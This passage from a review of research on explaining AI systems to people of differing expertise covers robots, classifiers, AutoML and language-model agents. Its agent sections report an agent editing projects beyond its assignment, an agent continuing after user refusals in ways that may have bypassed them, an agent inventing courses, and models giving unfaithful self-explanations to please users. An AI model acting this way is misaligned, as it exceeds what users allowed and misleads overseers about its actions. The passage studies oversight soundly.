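Finally, designers could state plainly what a display or a system can't do. In the paper's example, a bank in South Asia uses a lending system trained on North American data. A loan officer who knows this might overrule the system when it rejects a wealthy farmer whose income looks unusual by North American standards. Designers could add a similar note beside the robot's numbers, saying that the numbers rank the available actions but don't give the reasons for the ranking. This seems the easiest of the remedies and the most useful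 for prediction, because it tells people which questions they can use the numbers to answer.

### AI knowledge in later studies

Later research has tested people's understanding as well as their opinions. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) gave 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants. Everyone saw it first without explanations, then with one of three kinds of explanation: the most important features, changes that would alter the result, or the general ranking criteria. They rated both versions and judged five factual statements about each, such as that the second-placed person had more suitable skills.

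Managers who considered their AI literacy medium or high rated the dashboards significantly higher when they included explanations. The increase was not significant among managers who considered their literacy low. But that group was the smallest and its average ratings still rose slightly, so this is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than it seems.

The managers' factual understanding generally did not improve. Among low-literacy managers who were shown what would change a result, the average number of correct answers fell from 2.93 to 2.36 out of 5 (p = 0.031). Only highly literate managers who were shown the most important features clearly improved, from an average of 1.98 to 3.35. But their starting scores were unusually low, even compared with those of equally literate managers in the other groups, so some of the rise may be a return to normal. The study supports the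 suspicion that people who know more about AI can value an explanation without learning much from it. However, the managers were reading a dashboard, not predicting an agent, and people who rate their own literacy highly may be overconfident.

By contrast, *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that people with expert-level familiarity with AI trusted explanations less than people with little familiarity did, including explanations designed to mislead. An AI background may therefore make people more suspicious of persuasive prose while leaving them too impressed by numbers, although no single study has tested both on the same people. AI students are also not the only people who like numbers. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), eight of the people asked about explanations of algorithmic decisions wanted more statistics and numbers, partly because these helped them picture their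 situation.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating AI background as one thing. Truss and colleagues measured it two ways and got opposite results. People who often used AI systems gained more trust from the added text than people who seldom used them. But people who often used explanation tools gained less trust and less perceived understanding, perhaps because they could already read the charts. A study that combined the two measures into one "AI experience" score might show no effect.

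## One system explained to operators, engineers, data scientists and laypeople

In a factory, people with different jobs and training deal with the same machine. A process engineer may know a production line thoroughly without knowing any machine learning, and the reverse may be true of a data scientist. Comparing these groups can help separate the effect of an AI background from the effects of job and subject knowledge.

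*Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with staff at REHAU, which makes plastic products. REHAU was planning an agent to help operators adjust machines such as extruders, which melt plastic and press it into shape. The agent might only predict the product quality an operator's settings would give, or it might suggest settings, choose them and ask for confirmation, or run the machine while the operator supervised.

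The researchers held a pilot interview with the director of the automation department, then interviewed four other people, two with plant experience and two from the data department. None was a current operator, although two had started out as one. The findings about operators are therefore based on what their colleagues and managers think they want.

The director expected operators to ask for fewer explanations as the agent became more autonomous, and process engineers to ask for more. This makes sense, because an operator who must accept or reject a setting needs a reason, while one who only supervises has less to decide. But fewer questions from operators would not mean they needed to know less. When an autonomous agent ruins a batch, the operator can no longer tell the engineer which settings it chose and why, so the engineer has to find out from the agent.

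The main interviews gave more detail about each role:

| Role | What the interviewees thought people in it want |
|---|---|
| Operator | Two or three sentences on request, without graphs or formulas |
| Team leader | Text and some graphs |
| Production manager | Dashboards of overall performance and the causes of errors |
| Process engineer | Tools for studying the whole model and every decision that went wrong |
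| Data scientist | In-depth explanations, including formulas, and thorough statistical tests |

The planned agent would use a set of if-then rules, only a few of which apply at any moment. One interviewee thought operators could cope with up to four applicable rules at a time, however many the set contained. A process engineer would want to study the whole set, so for the extruder it should contain no more than 15 to 20 rules.

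How strongly people wanted a transparent model did not depend only on their AI background. The process engineer wanted the model to be as transparent as possible, partly to learn how to improve the production process. The data specialists also preferred transparency but would accept an opaque model if it performed much better and passed rigorous tests.

The interviewees also expected new operators to welcome explanations and experienced ones to need few. This fits the finding that skilled Minecraft builders worked more slowly with live explanations. But the interviewees thought a very experienced person might want a more detailed explanation when the agent found something that person had missed.

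### Turning a Q-value into a chance of success

Sometimes a change of units is enough to make a technical explanation more appealing. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, compared two ways of justifying a robot's moves. For a move east across an island, the technical explanation gave the Q-value, −0.411. The alternative gave a 65.6 percent probability of reaching the goal. The researchers describe three ways to obtain such a probability:

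- **Counting:** The robot records its moves during training and calculates what share of them belonged to successful runs. If it had moved east from a square 125 times, and 82 of those moves were part of runs that reached the goal, the probability would be 82/125, or 65.6 percent.
- **Learning:** The robot updates an estimate after every move, much as it does with a Q-value, but learns from whether it completed the task and not from points.
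- **Converting:** A formula turns the Q-value into a probability, with no extra records.

The conversion formula is

P ≈ ½ × log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

where R is the total reward for finishing the task. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. With a Q-value of 0.621 and a reward of 1, the formula gives 0.897, which is the 89.7 percent that participants saw for one of the moves.

A converted probability adds no information to the Q-value, and it can be wrong. Suppose a robot is certain to reach its goal in five moves, and each move of delay reduces the reward's value by 10 percent. The Q-value of the first move is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, which the formula converts to a 91 percent chance of success instead of 100 percent. A person who took that figure literally would expect the robot to fail about once in every 11 runs.

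Online workers rated the usefulness of eight explanations from 0 to 10. The researchers excluded people who had rushed, which left 183 participants. They compared 84 who rated their own machine-learning expertise at 0 to 2 out of 10 with 22 who rated it at 8 to 10.

| Explanation | Average rating, low expertise | Average rating, high expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of the chosen action | 1.38 | 7.41 |
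| Q-values of two actions | 2.50 | 7.26 |
| Probability for the chosen action | 7.25 | 8.58 |
| Probabilities for two actions | 7.88 | 8.15 |

Both groups preferred probabilities, by an average of 5.6 points among people with low expertise and 1.0 point among people with high expertise. These averages contradict a statement by Cruz and colleagues that experts preferred technical explanations. Experts may have rated bare Q-values highly partly because of the same faith in numbers that AI students showed when they ranked three robots.

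People with low expertise gave higher ratings to explanations that compared two actions, while people with high expertise gave slightly higher ratings to explanations of a single action. These differences are small and were not tested for significance. The two kinds of explanation also accompanied different robot moves, so the moves themselves could have affected the ratings. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, people reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on the applicant's features (p = 0.015).

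People without an AI background rated a percentage as more useful than an unexplained Q-value. Nobody had to predict a move, so the ratings don't show that the percentage helped anyone predict one. Participants also rated their own expertise, and only 33 of the 183 reported professional experience with machine learning.

### What mushroom experts noticed

Someone without AI training may know more about a system's subject than the people who built it. Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, studied this with a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or inedible. The model was 99.97 percent accurate on a public data set of 61,069 specimens, some of them artificially generated. The model took no actions, but the study is useful because three very different groups saw the same explanations.

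The 39 participants thought aloud as they went through 14 slides, which included charts of important features, if-then rules and changes that would reverse a prediction. Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms*, give the size of each group:

| Group | What they used the explanations for | How they rated them |
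|---|---|---|
| 13 mushroom experts | Judging the data behind the model | Rather understandable, moderately difficult |
| 8 students with data skills | Trying to work out how the model decides | Rather understandable, moderately or rather difficult |
| 18 students of social sciences and humanities | Trying to work out how the model decides | Rather incomprehensible, rather difficult |

The experts all said that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, and many wanted the data to cover things like habitat. They could therefore question whether the model would work in a real forest, which its accuracy on the data set could not establish. But when a chart contradicted what they knew, they stopped interpreting it, and they learned little about how the model reached its decisions.

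The students, by contrast, concentrated on the charts and mostly could not connect them to real mushrooms. Students with data skills found the charts easier, but Bobek and colleagues report that skill in reading charts made little difference to how well people interpreted the explanations overall. Some students trusted the model so much that they said they would set aside their own knowledge of mushrooms, which could be fatal if the model was wrong.

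Both groups of students liked the if-then rules. Under one rule, the model would classify any mushroom that had all of a few listed features as edible with 97.2 percent certainty. A rule like this may also help people predict the model, because they can check whether it applies to a new mushroom. The study did not ask participants to do this, and it measured understanding through interviews and ratings. The data-trained group had only eight students, so the comparison can suggest ideas about the effect of subject knowledge but cannot measure it reliably.

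### Understanding a model but not how it was made

Automated machine learning software builds a prediction model by trying many combinations of algorithms and settings. XAutoML gives people with different backgrounds the same views of the finished model and of the process that produced it. In *XAutoML*, Zöller, Titov and colleagues (2022) tested the tool with 36 people: 16 data scientists, 11 specialists in other fields, such as healthcare, and 9 researchers who study automated machine learning. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5 after seeing the software's usual output, then again after using XAutoML.

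| Statement | Domain experts | Data scientists | Automated-learning researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand what the model does | 3.05 → 4.32 | 2.77 → 4.42 | 3.11 → 4.11 |
| I have an idea what happened during the search for a model | 2.84 → 3.37 | 2.88 → 4.19 | 3.00 → 4.11 |

All three groups reported understanding the model much better, but domain experts gained less than half as much understanding of the search process as the others. In these averages, a doctor who also knew machine learning counted as both a domain expert and a data scientist. The gap would probably be wider without this overlap, since Zöller and colleagues report that people with little or no machine-learning knowledge gained only minor insight into the search. Some said they lacked the necessary mathematics, and others were not interested.

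A doctor deciding whether to use a model may not need to know how the software found it, but for a developer the search process can be the most important part. One researcher used the tool to replay a search that was supposed to build longer and longer models, and saw it suddenly switch to very short ones. This led to the discovery of a bug in the program.

The "before" ratings also show why self-reported understanding is unreliable. People who knew less about machine learning were more likely to say they understood what the model did (r = −0.33). When the researchers questioned them, they explained what the model was for, such as predicting strokes, but not how it behaved. After using XAutoML, most domain experts rejected the model the software had recommended, which is better evidence of learning than a higher rating. Still, everyone used XAutoML second and nobody tried a simpler tool,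 so part of the improvement could have come from practice or from having any charts at all.

### Why a job title is a poor guide

Before building XAutoML, Zöller and colleagues asked the same 36 people to rank 24 kinds of information by importance. The groups' rankings differed significantly for only eight. For example, domain experts cared more about what the columns in the data meant, and researchers cared more about how the software searched. But nearly everyone ranked the model's performance first, generally followed by explanations of its behaviour.

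More than half of the participants had expertise in at least two areas, so Zöller and colleagues argue for a single system in which people can hide what they don't need, rather than a separate display for each role. Their own version showed too much at first, and many users took about 40 minutes to get over their confusion.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more tailored approach, in which a language-model agent rewrites explanations for domain experts, data analysts or data scientists. It cites the XAutoML study as evidence that non-experts prefer visual explanations to text, but that study compared charts with the output of a programming notebook, not with plain prose. In the factory interviews, people thought operators would want prose and have no use for graphs.

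AI experience may not be a good basis for tailoring either. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, had 149 online participants check a system that flags abusive comments and highlights the words behind each decision. They measured how well participants thought they understood the system and how well they actually did. Of age, gender, AI experience and five personality traits, only age and openness to new experiences were related to actual understanding. A general online sample may have included few AI specialists, so engineers and laypeople could still differ. But the result suggests that asking ordinary users how much they know about AI does little to predict which of them will understand an explanation.

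How well people know a product may not predict how much detail they want in explanations of it, either. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025) found no relationship between the two among app users, who generally wanted short texts with a moderate amount of detail.

### Tests of tailored explanations

Identifying the audience doesn't ensure that a system's explanation will suit them. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to explain a plan for sharing building work between three robots and a person. The 15 AI experts and 4 finance and management specialists got a detailed, formal explanation, but 12 of these 19 people described it as a summary. The 13 non-experts got a short, casual list.

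Participants then chose the level of detail, tone and format they preferred and received a new version. For the level of detail, the results were close to even:

| Plan | Higher score for the new version | Same score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building work | 14 people | 6 | 12 |
| Farm work | 14 people | 8 | 10 |

The comparison is rough, because people first rated how appropriate the detail was and later rated whether it was better. AI experts responded more positively to the change of format. Nine of them gave the new version of the building plan a higher score and one gave it a lower score. Most participants said the new version helped them understand the plan, but nobody tested whether it did.

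Language models can also write at the wrong level for their readers. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4 answered "why" questions for readers at three levels of education. People acting as teachers often thought an answer was meant for a different level than intended. Newer models may be better at this, but a developer would still need to check with real readers.

Giving everyone basic explanations may be simpler than tailoring them. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026) tested a digital shopping adviser that could explain technical features, sort laptops into performance categories, or do both. Novices found the versions with explanations more helpful than categories alone, and they reported learning more when they had both. Experts' ratings did not differ significantly between versions. The study therefore recommends showing everyone the same interface, including the extra information. This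 fits the robot ratings, which also measured only what people liked. In those ratings, experts scored probabilities slightly higher than Q-values, even though the probabilities were meant for laypeople.

### Letting the reader open further layers

A layered explanation shows everyone the same short explanation and lets them open more detail, so designers don't have to guess who the reader is. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) proposes this for software that classifies patients' reviews, with a plain-language summary first and the phrases that influenced the result underneath.

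Layers would also address a concern raised by the factory's process engineer. With personalised explanations, an operator who called for help might see a different account of the fault from the engineer's, and they would have to reconcile the two before fixing the machine. With layers, both could start from the same sentence, and the engineer could open the rules behind it.

Some evidence suggests that showing less can save time without reducing understanding. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small screens. Every kind of explanation slowed people down, but short, structured ones slowed them less than unstructured text did. Understanding did not differ significantly among people who always saw the full text, people who always saw the structured version and people whose display adapted. The study did not test whether novices and experts need different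 layers.

Many studies in this area still measure mainly whether people like an explanation. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), for example, gave ten novices and ten experts three explanations, either one at a time or all together, to assess usability and satisfaction. A design in *Conversational Explanations* (2025) would be more informative. People see three image classifiers that make the same decisions on five pictures but have different explanations, then choose the one that will be most accurate on new pictures. Since the decisions are identical, only someone who understands the explanations can choose reliably. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) combines ratings with a quiz on what an explanation means, to check whether a chatbot's guidance corrects misreadings.

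To test explanations of an agent like the one planned at REHAU, researchers could give operators, process engineers and data scientists either a fixed explanation or a layered one. All three groups would predict the agent's next setting and say when they would overrule it, and the engineers would also look for the cause of a planted fault. Recording which layers people opened would show whether those who needed more detail looked for it.

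## What users and builders want to see from language-model agents

A process engineer at REHAU could read the planned factory agent's entire policy, because it would have no more than 20 if-then rules. Nobody can read a language-model agent's policy this way. A person gives such an agent a goal in ordinary language. The model writes a plan, then a request to use a tool, such as a web browser or a file editor. Software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then chooses another action, and the cycle continues until the model stops or a person interrupts. Some systems divide a job among several agents and run for hours.

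An agent's next action depends on everything the model has read so far, including web pages and error messages that the user may never see. The model's output is also partly random, so the same instruction can lead to different actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Someone who could predict each action with 90 percent accuracy would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time, assuming their errors were independent.

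People who use language-model agents ask mostly about the agent's plans, its limits and records of what it did. This may be because most people don't need to predict every action. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel needs to know whether it will pay without asking, but has little reason to care which menu it opens first.

### Where beginners' expectations failed

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people in the United States try two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Most of them often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before. Each person had 20 minutes for each of two tasks. The possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The interviewer asked from time to time what people thought was happening and what they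 expected next. The researchers did not score these predictions, but the sessions reveal several kinds of surprise:

| What the person wanted or expected | What happened | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Slides, but not in web code | Manus wrote them in HTML, the code behind web pages | The planned file format |
| An outline and some designs before any request for help | Operator first asked the person to sign in to Google Slides | A note that it had no slide editor of its own |
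| Slides about bats with enough text to give a talk | The slides were mostly photographs | A question about how much the speaker knew |
| "I don't know", or a link to more information | Manus recommended courses that did not exist | A note of which courses it had checked |
| A sign that something had gone wrong | Operator froze without an error message | A message that a website had blocked it |

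The researchers did not test the remedies in the last column. Most of them are short, and none requires any knowledge of machine learning.

The request to sign in confused people because they did not know their own role. Operator has a "Take Over" button that lets a person briefly control its browser, for instance to enter a password. One participant thought Operator wanted them to make the slides themselves and complained, "you're throwing the job back at me".

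Fourteen of the 31 people encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Many Operator users did not notice these errors. Some blamed the website or their computer's security settings, and one wondered whether their own ignorance was the problem. People who explain a failure this way learn nothing about the agent's error boundary. Today's agents are more capable than these two were, so they may freeze at login pages less often, but people still need to be able to tell whether an agent is slow or stuck.

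### Builders guess what users want

The people who decide what an agent displays often have to imagine its users. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, asked 14 people recruited through a large technology company to design how an agent would communicate while it used a coffee chain's website. For each click or scroll, a designer could show the action's name, a description, the agent's reasoning, or any combination of these. The designers then ran their agents on the real website.

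Participants imagined that end users might want little information, perhaps only action names and no plan, but for themselves they wanted a fuller picture of how the agent would approach the task. Liang and colleagues cite six people for this contrast. One of them had designed a display that showed only action names, then asked the agent to recommend items with oat milk. The agent opened the menu's categories one at a time. The designer could not work out the agent's strategy from the action names, and so could not judge whether it was working properly. A customer with the same display would probably have had the same trouble.

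Several designers changed their minds once they saw their agents run. One had chosen to show as much as possible and found that this produced "way too much text". Another liked to know exactly what an agent was going to do, but decided their design required too much of the user. Timing also mattered to one designer, who found the agent's reasoning helpful after it had made a decision but struggled to interpret its actions while it was still working.

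These designers had little experience with agents to base their guesses on. All of them used generative AI at least weekly, but only two had used an agent, and four had never seen a demonstration of one. In that respect they were much like the beginners who tried Operator and Manus.

### Limits for users or workings for developers

The 13 people interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) disagreed about what transparency means. All worked at a large technology company, and each had built a system of several cooperating language-model agents. Eight had technical jobs, such as software development, and five were in roles such as design or product management.

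Some thought transparency should mean telling users what the system cannot do. One said users don't know a tool's limitations, "the dos and the don'ts". Another pointed out that companies launch products with a list of everything the products can do, but very rarely with a list of what they can't.

Other participants put developers' needs first. One thought it was too early to offer end users much transparency, and wanted developers to see the system's inner workings so that they could debug it. Another wanted to know what information an agent had each time it made a decision, because an error could enter at that point. When agents pass work to each other, a mistake by one can spread to the rest, so a developer has to trace the messages between them to find its source. One participant suggested displaying these messages as a group chat or a flow diagram, depending on how the agents communicate.

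The two views are compatible if they concern different readers, and Naik and colleagues propose separate kinds of transparency for developers, users and people who check that a system follows the rules. But they interviewed only builders, so their evidence about users is second-hand. The beginners' sessions directly support the people who wanted to state limits, since many participants were unsure what the agents could do or how much detail a request needed. The case for keeping the workings from users is weaker, because someone who supervises an agent on a website has to find out why it has gone wrong, much as a developer does, even if they can't repair it.

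Builders may also put off thinking about transparency. One participant described a catch-22 in which companies need transparency to trust a system in the long run, but first want proof that it works. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then, users may have formed their expectations without help.

Published guidance for builders takes a broader view. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five questions that a user needs answered during a long job:

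- What is the agent doing now?
- Why did it make this decision?
- Which tools did it use, and with what inputs?
- Where should I step in?
- Can I undo this?

*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a set of design principles from Meta, similarly recommends that an agent reveal its inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions at a suitable depth. These principles are not findings about users, and "suitable" doesn't specify how much each person should see. The guide's five questions also leave out what the agent can't do. Model cards could cover this, but users of Operator and Manus had to discover it for themselves.

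### What software practitioners ask for

Software practitioners have more experience with agents than most people. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same views were common. The 107 who did not rule out having seen an agent ask for permission also answered questions about permissions and oversight. They could choose several improvements from a list:

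| What they want | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Lasting records, such as a log of the commands the agent ran | 57.9% |
| Finer controls over permissions or resources | 56.1% |
| More transparency about the agent's activity | 47.7% |
| A clearer view of what the agent has accessed | 45.8% |

The survey's options came from the interviews, so the shares measure how popular these ideas are, not what people would have asked for unprompted. One interviewee imagined a map of the computer's files showing where the agent had been and what it had seen.

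Controls can make some predictions unnecessary. If an agent has no access to a folder, its user doesn't have to guess whether it will change the files there. One survey respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly. But an agent's permissions are a poor guide to what it will do. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too.

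A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. Another interviewee turned down several of an agent's requests while it was fixing a program. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore want users to be able to reject either a single action or a whole approach. For example, a user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may not mind if it finds a way to finish without the password, or may want it to attempt nothing that requires the password, including resetting it.

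Of the 115 respondents, 73.0 percent believed that they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but 62.6 percent doubted whether agents were taking the actions they claimed. At least 41 people gave both answers, which can be consistent, since someone can understand how a tool works and still distrust its reports. Almost half of the interviewees, who had more room to explain themselves, described their understanding as partial or absent. One knew some basic principles of machine learning but not what their programming tool was doing "under the hood". Even people with a background in AI need information about the particular product.

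### Records that people can use

Many practitioners who want records don't always read what agents already show them. In the survey, 42.1 percent sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time or overloaded with information. A lasting record could still help them, because they could ignore it until something went wrong and then search it.

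Long records are less useful for finding errors that nobody suspects. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, supervised three jobs at once:

| Job | Attempts with a wrong result |
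|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online shopping basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The record contained the plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. Participants found it wordy and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. In the pizza task, one participant read that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

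The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished jobs. People found the most errors with a summary that treated the job as a specification, which they also liked best, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process, which they liked least. This is a rare case in which people preferred the display that helped them most, but a study of 12 people is too small to be conclusive.

The researchers then built a display that showed the job's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right (0.85). People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. For instance, a plan to look up both aquarium prices and subtract one from the other looks sensible even if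 the agent has included a ticket for a toddler who gets in free. A record of the agent's reasoning can also mislead people, because the stated reasons may not be the ones behind its action.

Some people want to ask questions about an agent's record of its work as well as read it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a trial in which an agent explained each step of its work. Participants found the results easier to check, but one noted that the agent did not explain why it had chosen one option over the others. Three wanted to ask follow-up questions.

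### Do laypeople want less detail?

Much of the support for this common claim comes from what technical people believe others want. The coffee-shop designers imagined users who wanted only action names, and one builder whom Naik and colleagues interviewed thought users would benefit from high-level summaries. The idea that factory operators want two or three sentences also came from the operators' colleagues and managers.

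The beginners who tried Operator and Manus disagreed about how much of the agent's work they wanted to see. Shome and colleagues name three who preferred to see only the final result and three who wanted progress updates, either to supervise the agent or to feel confident in it. People in both groups found the logs hard to read because important steps looked the same as routine ones, so they may have objected to how the information was presented as much as to the amount.

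Their ratings varied by task, so they don't show a simple preference for less information either. Manus displayed a detailed log, while Operator showed little of its work. On a 100-point usability scale, Operator scored higher for holiday planning (88.8 to 78.0), but Manus scored higher for slides (90.6 to 69.8). Operator often stalled while making slides, so people probably judged the agents largely by how well they completed the tasks.

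Liang and colleagues also observed 20 end users as they booked holiday rentals and shopped with a mock agent that a researcher secretly controlled. The users' comments covered all 21 topics in the researchers' list of design questions, including the agent's plan, reasoning and abilities. Some comments may have been about what users considered unimportant, but people who were not designing the agent did at least comment on these topics.

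Technical people also complain about too much detail. Some practitioners skipped an agent's reasoning, and some technology employees found its record repetitive. No study here gave the same agent and displays to people with and without an AI background, so the two groups may still differ in how much detail they want. But the evidence better fits a difference in which details they want. Beginners had little use for a list of tool calls, but needed to know what the agent could do, what it required of them and whether it was stuck.

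What people want may also differ from what they need. One participant preferred to see only the final result and called the agent's output "almost an overwhelming amount of information". When the agent later got stuck in a loop because it lacked access to something, the same person regretted not doing more to find the problem. A brief message that the agent was blocked would have suited both the preference and the need.

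### How supervision changes with experience

Usage data, unlike interviews, show what people do with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
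|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users review each action before allowing it, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). If Anthropic is right, new users need to understand each proposed action, while experienced users need to notice when the agent departs from the plan.

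Other explanations are possible. Many new users may have approved each action only because that was the default setting. People who dislike the agent also tend to stop using it before they reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

Users can approve an agent's actions without thinking about them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of permission requests, which the company takes as a sign that many do so by reflex. Anthropic published the figure to justify a new default that asks for approval less often. The rate alone can't prove that many users approve by reflex. Suppose two of every 100 requests are dangerous. A user who approves 97 could have refused both dangerous requests or approved both.

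The practitioners' accounts suggest that both habit and judgement affect how they review agents' requests. While 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about requests over time, 76.6 percent said they looked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. A display that highlights these higher-access requests would suit how practitioners say they already work.

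Anthropic studied task expertise separately from time spent with an agent, in an analysis of 400,000 sessions. Its language model, Claude, judged from each transcript how well the person knew the task and whether the session succeeded. The strictest measure of success required firm evidence, such as passing tests. After adjusting for factors including the type and estimated value of the work, 15 percent of novices' sessions met this standard, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with at least intermediate expertise. Having a technical job made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations succeeded 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent.

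Claude rated people's expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them, so a session that went well could make someone look more expert. The study measured success and did not test whether people could predict what the agent would do.

Still, the division of work in these sessions suggests what a useful record might contain. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. In one of the company's examples, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python tells the agent exactly which rules a script must enforce, then catches a case the script gets wrong. A list of the rules the script applies, with the exceptions, would probably help this accountant more than a record of every edit to the code.

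## Predicting a language model from its own explanations

An accountant who wants to know which rules a script applies can ask the agent that wrote it. A language model will fluently explain almost anything it does, but its explanation may not be faithful. Researchers call an explanation faithful only if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether models' self-explanations are faithful, partly because models can give coherent but misleading reasons to please the user. Faithfulness is also hard to test because a model's answers and explanations vary from run to run, so a single mismatch is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

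Someone who works with a model may care more about whether its explanations help them predict it. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model whose explanations state that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This would be a bad rule, but if the explanation is accurate, users can predict that the model will refuse a history question containing the word and answer a dangerous question that doesn't.

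### Testing an explanation on related questions

Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which a model's explanation of one answer lets someone predict its answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced this test for explanations in ordinary prose. In their simplest example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader uses the explanation to predict its answers to other questions, and the researchers then put those questions to the model. The results might be:

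| Related question | Answer the explanation implies | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can owls fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No |
| Could a goose cross a river without a bridge? | Yes | Yes |
| Can bats fly? | None, since bats are not birds | Yes |

Precision is the share of correct predictions among the questions that the explanation covers. The explanation doesn't cover the bat question, so precision here is 3/4, or 75 percent.

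Generality measures how varied the covered questions are. It is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of them. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of main words two questions share by the number of different main words they contain between them. The sparrow and owl questions contain three different main words and share one, "fly", so their similarity is 1/3. The goose question shares no main words with the others, so its similarity to each is 0. Three of the six pairs have a similarity of 1/3 and three have a similarity of 0, so the average is 1/6 and generality is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the two measures, so an explanation can score high on one and low on the other.

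Readers can disagree about what an explanation covers. One model said that monkeys do not outlive humans, and explained its answer by comparing their average lifespans. Some people thought they could use this explanation to predict whether the model would say that turtles outlive sharks, because it showed the model's method. Others disagreed because the explanation didn't give lifespans for turtles or sharks. So the researchers told people to predict only what followed logically from the explanation and common knowledge.

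An explanation can mislead even when every statement in it is true. When asked whether it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and that pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it answered no.

In the main experiment, people recruited online predicted how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions, and precision averaged about 80 percent. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (r = 0.01). When Chen and colleagues made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 percent, so people's predictions did depend on the explanation. But nobody made predictions without an explanation, so the 80 percent figure does not show how much the explanations helped.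 Someone who simply assumed that the model would repeat its first answer might also have been right quite often.

### Gains when other models make the predictions

Later studies compare predictions made with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

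If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the normalised gain is 10/30, or 33 percent.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. A typical question described a patient and asked whether they had heart disease. The related question changed one or two details, such as the patient's age. Every model's explanations improved predictions of its answers by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or a normalised gain of 11 to 37 percent. Five other language models made the predictions, so these figures do not show how much the explanations would help a person.

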